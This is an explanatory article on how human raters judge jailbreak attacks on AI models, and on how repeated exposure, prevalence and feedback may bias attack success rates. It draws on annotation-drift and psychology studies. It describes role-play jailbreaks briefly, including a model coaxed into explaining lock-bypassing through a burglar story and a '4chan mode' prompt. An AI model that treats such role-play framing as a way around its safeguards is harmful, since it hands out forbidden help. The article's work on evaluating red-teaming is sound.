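# Rater bias from repeated exposure to one attack style in red-teaming and annotation

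## How people judge attacks on AI models and where bias can enter

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find prompts that make it produce harmful or forbidden output. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside researchers do it afterwards. Both usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that someone judged to have produced such output. A person who labels or scores the responses is called a rater.

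Raters often see the same attack style many times. An attack style is the recurring form of an adversarial prompt, such as role-play or gradual escalation, as distinct from the harm the attacker seeks. A rater who has judged three hundred role-play attacks may read the next one differently from a newcomer. If this exposure has shifted the rater's standard, the attack success rate will change even though the model has not. If everyone on the project has read the same attacks, comparing their ratings may not reveal the shift.

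### From a prompt to a number

An attacker writes the prompts and a rater judges the model's responses, though one person may do both jobs. Attackers can be crowdworkers, staff, hired specialists or programs. Raters may give a yes or no, or use a scale of four or five points.

Role-play is an old style of attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes asking a model to enter "4chan mode", named after the web forum, and getting offensive text in response. Suppose an attacker wants instructions for breaking into a house, and the model refuses the plain request. The attacker then asks it to play a retired burglar telling his grandson about his best job. The model replies in character for six paragraphs, one of which explains how the burglar got past the lock on the back door. A rater sees the request and the reply and has to pick a label.

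The label depends on the written rule. The instructions for *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (attacks that get round a model's safety training), count a response as harmful if it materially assists the request. Surface wording alone does not decide the label. Under that rule, the label depends on the paragraph about the lock, and the grandson makes no difference. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that varies with the request. For hacking, weapons or serious violence, an attack succeeds if the model agrees and gives steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction do not count. Neither set of examples includes burglary, so a rater would have to decide how serious it is before deciding whether the story excuses it.

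If the scale has several points, researchers choose a cutoff and count each score as a success or failure. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Wan and colleagues counted 48 successes among 1,040 responses, or 4.6%.

### Attackers who graded themselves

The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic is the best-documented early case. Its 324 crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and at the end rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The instructions did not define "harmful". The crowdworkers reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

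To see whether others would agree, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when successful attacks are rare. Two raters who each label a random 5% of responses harmful will agree about 90% of the time, even with no shared judgment. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

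Kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The last rise is modest, but it fits the suspicion that people who wrote an attack judge it differently from people who only read it. It does not show that attackers overrate their own attacks, because kappa does not measure whose ratings are higher. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that their crowdworkers had the knowledge to judge some answers, such as instructions for making a bomb.

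Later projects separated the jobs more carefully. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind collected 8,360 dialogues and asked two raters per dialogue to judge, on a four-point scale and with written reasons, whether the model had broken a given rule. When the two ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read both sets of reasons and added another rating. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was 0.50, so disagreement remained despite the written reasons and arbitration. Raters differed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Some blamed the attacker for tricking the model into a bad answer. Raters also disagreed about dialogues in which the attacker had first talked the model into a point of view. All of these disagreements concern the form of the attack, and a rater who reads one form all week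 has many chances to settle such a question privately.

Wording can sway raters even without repeated exposure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, reports harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The raters judged prompts rather than model responses, so applying the finding to responses is an inference.

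### Who judges now

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers found in a June 2025 search. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 13 used human annotation. Classifiers (models trained to flag harmful text) appeared in 39 papers, and 35 used a general language model as the judge, often alongside other methods. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

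Interviews with 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provide similar evidence. Eight of the practitioners used some form of human evaluation, and most of the 22 named no criteria for choosing raters. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence of how large developers staff this work.

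Human judgment still matters when automated judges score attacks, because researchers choose and check those judges by comparing them with human labels. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), members of the research team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, and the automated evaluator matched them on 89.0%. After an initial comparison, the team relabelled every disagreement blind. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise compares six automated judges with human labels, and uses the term "agreement" rather than correctness because those labels may contain noise. When Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators to identical outputs, the success rates for individual models ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, and they judged the evaluators by how closely each matched one person's labels. Bias in a few hundred human labels could therefore influence which evaluator researchers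 choose, and so distort a figure based on a vast number of machine judgments.

Recent papers report much higher agreement between raters than the 2022 study did. Two raters for *AI Security Leaderboard* reached a kappa of 0.80 on the fifth of the sample that both labelled, and three raters for *JailMeter* (2026), a method for judging jailbreaks, reached 0.86 on 100 responses. Written criteria and simpler labels probably explain part of the increase, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *JailMeter* treats its 0.86 as confirmation that the labels are reliable, but raters who share a bias can also agree closely.

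### How exposure builds up

From here on, exposure means the number of items of one attack style that a rater has already judged. It can reach the hundreds without anyone planning it.

In the 2022 study, about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of some 600 each, and rated each attack themselves when they finished it. Many of those attacks probably differed in style, but some workers, who were paid by the batch, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group beginning with a given letter. Other projects assign the style. For the Korean model family in the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), each worker received an attack topic and a method type, attacked several models at once, scored the responses and then wrote safe ones. A worker who is repeatedly assigned the same method type becomes a specialist in both using and judging it. Some projects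 add an outside check. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a red-teaming effort on image generators, participants labelled their own attempts, and five trust-and-safety raters then labelled the submissions again.

Batching by attack method has the same effect on people who only judge. All 1,040 responses that Wan labelled came from one attack, GCG, which adds a machine-optimised string to the request. She had labelled 520 more in a pilot, so by the last item she had already seen 1,559 others. GCG is unusual because the repetition is more in the results than in any recognisable story, and 992 of the 1,040 attacks failed. The paper presents her labels as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth, which is fair. She was the only rater, so her labels can't be compared with anyone else's.

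Bias can also enter when specialists rate dialogues on their own subject. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues gave medical dialogues to medical professionals and public-interest topics to fact-checkers. Subject is distinct from attack style, but where a subject invites one style, its specialists will see that style repeatedly. Judging by the number of people in each job, at least 198 of the 313 participants must also have both attacked and rated, although nobody saw the same dialogue twice.

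Datasets and release cycles also expose raters to the same attack styles repeatedly. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many prompts in two popular datasets were rewordings of one another. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes re-running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer work. This is sensible engineering, but it means that anyone who reviews the results sees old styles again with each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* instead sampled jailbreak techniques at random, so its human-labelled set contained a mixture of techniques.

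These projects establish that heavy exposure happens in red-teaming. They were not designed to test whether it changed anyone's labels.

### Other reasons for a label to change

An exposure effect is a change in how a rater judges an item, caused by having seen its attack style before. Several more ordinary things can look like this effect.

Random error has no consistent direction. A rater might give the burglar's story a 2 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday for no identifiable reason, and over many items these differences largely cancel out in an average score. Fatigue shifts ratings in one direction, or at least makes them less reliable. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for automated safety testing, lists fatigue among the burdens of manual red-teaming because the work exposes people to harmful content. A tired rater at the end of a shift will skim role-play and plain requests alike, and should recover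 at least in part after a night's sleep. An exposure effect, by contrast, should be stronger for the repeated style than for a style the rater has not seen.

Raters also differ from the start in severity, their general readiness to call a response harmful. The opposite of severity is leniency. In *STAR*, raters who belonged to the group under attack found the hate-speech rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. Such a gap can arise without any earlier exposure, but it can still distort a trend if the severe raters happen to work in the first month and the lenient ones in the second.

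Judgments can also change because the rules were deliberately changed. Wan wrote her labelling criterion after the pilot and fixed it before the main round, so any difference between the two rounds could come from the new rule and not from her having read 520 responses. The choice of rule alone can change the result substantially. Using the same scores from one automated judge, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted every score of 3 or more out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only the maximum.

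Drift is any change over time in a rater's severity or accuracy, whatever the cause. Researchers have measured drift in other kinds of labelling, and an exposure effect is one possible cause of it.

### Consistency, sensitivity and criterion

Agreement between raters measures how closely different people's labels match on the same items. To measure a rater's agreement with their own earlier labels, the rater labels some old items again, without being told they are repeats and after enough time to forget them, and the same kappa formula is applied to the two sets of labels. If a whole team grows lenient together, its members may keep agreeing with each other while each of them agrees less and less with their own labels from the first week.

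Neither measure shows what kind of change took place. For that, psychologists use signal detection theory, which needs a reference label for each item, meaning a label fixed by a separate expert procedure. The hit rate is the share of truly harmful responses that the rater calls harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the rater calls harmful. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Then:

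d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first quantity, d′, measures sensitivity, which is how well the rater tells harmful responses from harmless ones. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence of harm the rater needs before calling a response harmful. A positive c means the rater is lenient, and a negative c means the rater is severe. After two hundred burglar stories, a rater might want more than one suggestive paragraph before calling a response harmful, which would raise c. Or the rater might stop reading closely and miss the paragraph about the lock while flagging harmless banter, which would lower d′. Practice might equally raise d′.

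In the invented figures below, a rater starts with a hit rate of 0.84 and then changes in one of two ways. Both changes cut the hit rate to 0.69. The last two columns give the attack success rate the rater would report if 50% or 5% of the responses were truly harmful.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Reported rate, 50% harmful | Reported rate, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
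| At the start | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 19% |
| More lenient | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 38% | 10% |
| Less sensitive | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 33% |

The reported rate is p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate, where p is the true share of harmful responses. When few attacks work, as in Wan and colleagues' data, the reported rate depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. A rater who has become lenient then makes the model look safer, while one who has become careless makes it look more dangerous. If p is 50%, the careless rater reports the same rate as before but assigns almost twice as many wrong labels.

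## Evidence that raters' standards change during annotation

Nobody appears to have tested the exposure effect directly in red-teaming. A direct test would give some raters many attacks of one style and others only a few, then have both groups judge the same new responses. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026, one of them limited to papers since June 2025, found no such experiment. One may still exist, because the searches didn't cover psychology and medical journals or AI companies' unpublished research.

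The available evidence comes from studies in which people labelled tweets, web texts and sentences from research papers. In every study, some labels changed, but the results seldom show why. Applying these results to how people rate attacks is an inference.

### A small fall within fifty tweets

The evidence closest to a controlled test concerns hate speech. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed the labels that 908 people in the United States gave to 3,000 tweets. Each person labelled one batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers had sorted the tweets into batches at random and shuffled each batch, so if position made no difference, raters should have marked about as many tweets hateful at the end of a batch as at the start.

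They marked fewer. Beck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the labels:

P(yes at position k) = a + b × k

The slope b was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. By the fiftieth tweet, raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label a tweet as hate speech than at the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. The slopes barely changed when the researchers controlled for the rater, the batch or the layout of the questionnaire. Controlling for the rater matters because some people quit early. If the stricter raters had quit first, the share of tweets labeled hateful or offensive would have fallen without anyone changing their standard.

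The fall varied across the study's five layouts. Some raters answered both questions on one screen, some answered them on two consecutive screens, and some answered one question for all fifty tweets before starting on the other. Of the ten combinations of layout and label, five showed a statistically significant fall and none showed a rise. Hate-speech labels fell significantly only in two layouts that asked about offensive language first, but the offensive-language labels showed no similar pattern. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, since every layout involved the same number of tweets and questions, but they could not test this. The estimated starting rate for hate speech ranged from 28% to 35% depending on layout alone, a wider gap than the whole fall from first tweet to last.

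Random order is not enough to establish a cause here, because the study drew only one order per batch and showed it to all fifteen people who labelled that batch. The rates at positions 1 and 50 therefore come from two different sets of 60 tweets. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the rate would fall even if no rater's standard changed. Randomization makes a large imbalance unlikely, but it does not rule out an imbalance of two or three percentage points.

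The published standard errors probably understate this risk. The standard error for hate speech, 0.00015, is about what you would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but the fifteen labels of each tweet are correlated. If the share of raters who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tweets, the standard error rises to about 0.0004, and chance could easily produce a slope of −0.00057. The offensive-language slope would still be about twice its standard error. The 0.3 is a guess, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the offensive-language result is the more reliable of the two.

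The fixed order also makes it impossible to tell what caused the change. Raters might judge each tweet by contrast with the previous one, learn the task, or get bored. Separating these explanations would require showing the same tweet to different raters at different positions and after different tweets.

Red-teamers and raters can work through far more than fifty items. The busiest crowdworkers in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues averaged about 600 attacks each. Extending the trend from fifty tweets to 600 would lower the hate-speech rate by 34 percentage points from a start of about 31%, which is impossible. The decline must slow somewhere, but the data do not show where. In the second phase of *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares the harmfulness of eight model releases, 12 raters produced 34,848 ratings of 2,904 responses, or 2,904 ratings each. That is nearly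 sixty times the length of a batch of tweets. The first phase had 17 raters at about 2,800 ratings each, so any comparison between the phases depends on both panels having applied the same standard throughout.

Finally, the tweets did not share a style, so the study offers no comparison between a repeated style and an unfamiliar one.

### The same rater, weeks later

Having raters judge the same items twice gives a cleaner comparison, because the items cannot have become milder in the meantime. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 speakers of German and English to mark 96 texts as hateful or not hateful. Two to eight weeks later, they asked the same people to label the texts again, with half of the texts now in the other language. The 22 raters who finished both rounds and passed every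 attention check repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49).

Switching languages does not explain the changes, because raters were slightly more consistent across languages (76.9%) than within one language (72.3%). Individual raters' consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the rater at 20.0% may have confused the two answers, whose order on the screen varied.

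A later study, *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same figure on different tasks. Sixteen raters judged 50 items for each of four questions: whether a text is offensive, whether its sentiment is positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an expression refers to anything. When they judged the items again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. The figure was 74.4% for offensive language and ranged from 69.2% to 80.5% for the other tasks. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so the result probably overstates how often people change their minds about ordinary items.

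Neither study had raters do much labelling between the two rounds, and each round in the 2023 study took under half an hour. The raters' inconsistency is therefore best treated as a baseline, with about a quarter of labels on difficult items changing even without heavy exposure to anything. If raters in a red-teaming project reverse a quarter of their old labels, that alone does not show an exposure effect.

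The direction of label changes matters more than their number. Suppose a rater calls 40 of 100 responses harmful in the first week, then relabels the same responses in the fourth week and changes 25 labels. If 13 change from harmful to harmless and 12 change the other way, the harmful count becomes 39. If 22 change from harmful to harmless and 3 change the other way, it becomes 21. The rater's consistency is 75% in both cases, but only the second would noticeably distort an attack success rate.

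The 2023 study suggests that much of the change in individual raters' labels may have been random rather than shared. The majority vote stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, while the average individual's label stayed the same for 74.5%. Random changes would tend to cancel out across raters, but a shift by everyone in the same direction would not. This evidence is weak, because a majority can also survive a shared shift on any text where its margin was wide.

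Other results also suggest stability. Consistency in the 2023 study did not fall further as the gap grew from two weeks to eight, although there were few data points at the longer gaps. The researchers cite a project on abusive language in which experts worked under closer supervision and reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels. However, the 2025 paper reviews an older translation study in which consistency kept declining over intervals of one week, two weeks and a month. Training, clear rules and the task itself may each explain some of the difference between these projects.

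Few projects check whether raters' standards change during annotation. When Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers for the 2025 study, they found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with their own earlier labels, and over a quarter of those gave too little information to work out the time between labels. They also doubted that raters would often agree closely with each other while disagreeing with their own past labels, except when attitudes changed across society, as they did after the #MeToo movement. Raters on a team that spends a month reading the same attack style could shift together in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

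### A team whose agreement fell

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project of about ten weeks in which three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, measured by a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With five labels, this means raw agreement fell from about 94% to about 68%.

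Agreement fell mostly late in the annotation. Kappa was still 0.82 in the fourth batch, by the end of which each student had labelled about 2,000 tweets, but dropped to 0.64 in the fifth. Nearly all the disagreement was between neutral and either negative or positive labels.

Abdulmumin and colleagues think two of the students had begun to label on autopilot, because their runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a careful rater who labels tweets in random order will produce runs. Their expected length is 1/(1 − Σp²), where p is the share of each label, which gives about 1.6 for the final mixture of labels in this dataset. A slightly different mixture of tweets in the later batches could account for part of the increase. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds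 per tweet to under 9, but they labelled the tweets they disagreed on no faster than the others.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The time between raters averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, as coursework and end-of-term deadlines spread the work out. It rose together with the number of tweets already labelled, so the study cannot show which of them affected agreement.

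Working at the same time may have raised the students' early agreement, in which case part of the later decline was a return to a normal level. The labelling tool hid their answers from one another, but people who label the same tweet within a minute are working at the same time, perhaps in the same room. A kappa of 0.98 is also remarkably high for a judgment as subjective as sentiment.

The falling kappa shows that the three students moved apart, but not whether any of them became more severe or more lenient.

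### A thousand judgments of one construction

The closest parallel to judging one attack style repeatedly is a study of the phrase "rather than" in natural language processing papers, where it has become far more common since 2019 (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*). Two of the researchers, called A1 and A2 in the paper, each read 1,000 uses of the phrase in context and marked the ones that annoyed them. They did not know which year or paper a sentence came from, and each saw the sentences in a different random order. The items shared one form but varied in content, much as role-play attacks do.

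To measure drift, the team took 80 items that each rater had seen early and repeated them later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 and A2 to 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while A2 changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither pattern suggests a steady move in one direction.

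The rates show a similar pattern for A1. Over successive fifths of the work, A1 found 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% of uses annoying, so any rise was over after the first 200 items. A2 was less steady. A2 found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on another day. There was no trend within either batch. The team had analysed the first batch between the two, which may have changed what A2 noticed. If raters of attacks behave in the same way, their standards might shift after a meeting or a weekend and hold steady while they work. A smoothed average over the whole project could hide these shifts.

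This is the best evidence that a person can judge hundreds of items of one form without much change, but it could have missed a modest effect. Each fifth holds about 200 items, so at a rate near 10% its standard error is about two percentage points, and a fall as large as the one Beck and colleagues reported would be hard to detect. The repeated items are even weaker evidence, because only seven of A1's labels moved into or out of "annoying", and even a six-to-one split would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both raters also co-wrote the paper and expected the recent uses to annoy them, and they were reporting a personal reaction. Raters applying a written rule about harmful responses might be more consistent, or they might have more room to reinterpret the rule.

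A1 noticed that the construction grew more annoying with repetition, and that variants that had not stood out at first became easy to spot. Some of the labels fit this account. All four of the 2019 uses that A1 marked as annoying came in the second batch. In a further set labelled some time later, A1 found 17.9% of the uses from 2026 annoying, up from 11.5% in the original thousand, while A2's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set also contained many sentences written by AI models, so the context had changed along with the raters' experience. Even so, the gap between the two raters' rates on the same kind of item widened after both had read the same thousand sentences.

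*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) describes a rater who had the opposite impression from A1's. Three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and four months later two of them scored 250 of the texts again. In an interview afterwards, one said that several subjective texts in a row might have led them to look for signs of objectivity, and so to score the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. A red-teaming equivalent would be a rater who has just read five detailed sets of instructions for making weapons and passes the sixth because it leaves out the quantities.

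This is one person's recollection, and the study did not test it. The two raters' repeated scores correlated with their original ones at 0.579 and 0.419, but this is weak evidence that their standards changed. The researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle on a second attempt whatever the rater has read in between. The two raters agreed with each other much better the second time, with a correlation of 0.678, which fits that explanation.

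A1 therefore seems to have become more severe with repetition, while the Estonian rater suspected something closer to leniency, and the tweet raters found less to object to as they went on. A project manager cannot assume the direction or size of the bias.

### What a change would do to a comparison of attacks

A change in standards matters most when it affects one attack style more than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of attack success rates, explains that even fully standardized comparisons can mislead if the judge's error rates vary between jailbreak methods. It discusses an earlier finding that the measured success rate falls as responses get longer. Extra text rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so the judge's errors may have varied with length.

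The same could happen when a human judge is repeatedly exposed to one attack style. Suppose that role-play and gradual escalation each have a true success rate of 20%. A rater who is new to escalation judges it with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and so reports a 30% success rate. After reading hundreds of role-play attacks, the same rater has become lenient towards them, with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, and so reports 19%. Escalation then appears about 50% more effective than role-play, although their true success rates are equal. These error rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured real ones for raters of attacks.

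The last column of the table is inference throughout, since every study in it concerned a task other than attack judging.

| Study | Exposure varied | Result | What it implies for attack judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Position in a batch of 50 mixed tweets, in one fixed order per batch | Hate-speech labels fell by about 2.8 points and offensive-language labels by about 4.5 | Success rates may fall slightly within a session; the effect of hundreds of similar attacks is unknown |
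| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023 | None deliberately; a gap of two to eight weeks | Raters repeated 74.5% of their labels | Some reversals are normal, so count their direction |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025 | None deliberately; a gap of two weeks | Raters repeated 74.2% of their labels on hard items | Borderline responses will probably produce the most reversals |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Seven batches of 500 tweets, with growing gaps between raters | Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 | Raters can drift apart; high agreement would not rule out a shared shift |
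| Zamaraeva and colleagues | 1,000 uses of one phrase, in two batches | Raters kept 61 and 67 of 80 labels; one rate stayed flat after the first fifth and the other jumped between batches | Long exposure to one form need not cause steady drift; check for jumps between sessions |
| Gailit and colleagues | None deliberately; one rater recalled runs of similar texts | The rater suspected scoring the next text as more objective | A run of flagrant responses might make a milder one look harmless |

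## What psychology experiments predict about the direction of the bias

In psychology experiments, judgments have become more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, depending mostly on how often the target appeared and whether people received feedback on their mistakes. People who worry about repeated exposure usually expect only the lenient shift, because they assume raters will habituate and stop finding anything shocking. The experiments used dots, faces, blood cells, luggage and emails, so every application to red-teaming below is an inference.

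### Rare targets can widen a category

People who judge a long series of items sometimes widen a category when its members become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* by asking 21 students whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. About half the students saw an even mixture throughout. For the others, the share of dots from the blue half of the range was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. By the last 200 dots, these students were more likely to call an in-between dot blue than they had been at the start, while the students who saw an even mixture had not changed.

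The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. In the version closest to judging attacks, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short written research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

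The effect was hard to prevent, at least with dots. It still appeared when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become less common, when the decrease in blue dots was abrupt, and when they asked students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. Compared with no instruction, the estimated effect was about 27% larger when students were only asked to be consistent, and about 30% smaller when they were also offered the bonus. Each group had only about 23 students, so these differences may be due to chance. The researchers did not test warnings or payment with faces or proposals.

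A developer who patches a model creates similar conditions, because harmful responses become rare. In an invented example, the true success rate of role-play attacks falls from 50% to 6%. A rater with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 reports a success rate of 50% before the patch and, if their standard stays the same, 20% after it. If rarity makes the rater more severe, with a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, the reported rate after the patch is 35%. An equally large shift towards leniency would give 10%. The direction of the shift matters because the same patch could seem to remove less than a third of successful attacks or four-fifths of them.

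These experiments are also evidence against simple habituation. In the ethics experiment, students who saw a constant mixture read about 80 unethical proposals each, and were just as likely to reject an ambiguous one at the end as at the beginning. Judgments shifted when the rate of bad items changed, but the number of bad items seemed to have little effect. For red-teaming, this would mean that a rater's standard should stay roughly the same after three hundred role-play attacks with a steady success rate.

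The effect also ran in reverse in an experiment with 22 students. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% for one group, that group narrowed its idea of blue. Raters might likewise become more lenient as attackers refine a style and it works more often.

### Comparison with other items

One explanation for this widening is that people judge each item partly by comparing it with others they have seen. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a version called range–frequency theory, which combines an item's position between the lowest and highest values seen with its rank among all the items. In a common form:

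J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the judgment, R is the item's position in the range from 0 to 1, F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w is the weight given to the range.

Suppose a rater has seen eleven responses whose harmfulness runs evenly from 0 to 10. A borderline response at 5 has R = 0.5 and F = 0.5, so J is 0.5 whatever the weight. After a patch, the rater sees nine responses below 5, the same borderline response, and one at 10. R is still 0.5, but F rises to 0.9. With equal weights, J rises to 0.7, so the response seems more harmful although its text hasn't changed.

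If the single worst response were at 20 instead of 10, R would fall to 0.25 and J to about 0.58, so one flagrant response would undo most of the shift. This is consistent with an experiment Levari published in 2022, in which, Albrecht and Spektor report, extending the range of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the widening.

Comparison with the previous item can also push a judgment away from it, which psychologists call a contrast effect. A mildly harmful response may look harmless after a recipe for a nerve agent and alarming after ten polite refusals. The Estonian rater who suspected that a run of subjective texts had affected the next score described something similar. Judgments can instead move towards the previous item, which is called assimilation, so the direction of the bias is not guaranteed.

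If the order is random, contrast should push some labels up and others down, with little effect on the average. Contrast would bias a comparison if attacks were grouped in blocks, for instance if raters always judged mild role-play after a block of flagrant weapons requests. Even when the average is unaffected, a standard that shifts from item to item adds errors and so lowers measured sensitivity.

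### Rare targets can also go unnoticed

In visual search, people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. Here rarity usually has the opposite effect, and people miss a larger share of the targets. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

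Their meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations in the criterion c (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly changed, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations and an interval that included zero. Larger falls in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in the criterion. They estimate that a fall of 44 percentage points, as in the patched model above, would shift it about one standard deviation further than a fall of 25 points.

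The reported average shift is probably too large, though its direction is much more certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies that find little or no shift go unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so hiring experienced raters might not remove the effect.

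A leading explanation is that people need more evidence before they identify something as a target and also stop searching sooner. Both could matter for an attack that hides its useful content. Finding the one paragraph about the lock in the burglar's story is a search task, and a rater who expects another harmless story may stop reading before reaching it. Deciding whether that paragraph gives enough help to count as harmful is closer to judging an in-between dot. The same rater could therefore miss instructions hidden in long replies while becoming harsher on borderline content that is easy to see.

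### Feedback changes the direction

The dot and suitcase experiments differ in several ways, and feedback turned out to be an important one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each set, 50% of the first 200 dots and 10% of the rest came from the blue half of the range. When blue became rare, the same 51 people analysed called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Their sensitivity stayed about the same, but their criterion moved in opposite directions in the two conditions.

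The researchers suggest that people keep track of their answers when they get no feedback and of their mistakes when they do. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "not blue" may suspect they've become too strict and relax their standard. Feedback could have the opposite effect on the rater of the patched model. When half of 100 responses are harmful, that rater makes 8 misses and 8 false alarms. After the patch, the same error rates produce 1 miss and 15 false alarms. A rater who heard about every mistake would mostly hear about false alarms, and might start demanding more evidence of harm.

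Feedback can also affect judgments after it stops. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who started without feedback widened the rare category, as people had with dots. Those who started with feedback kept their stricter standard after it stopped and did not widen the category.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) used a task closer to real work, in which participants looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. For 25 novices, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, once with feedback and once without. With feedback, both the novices and a separate group of medical experts became more reluctant to report blast cells, though the effect was smaller in the experts. Neither group shifted much without feedback.

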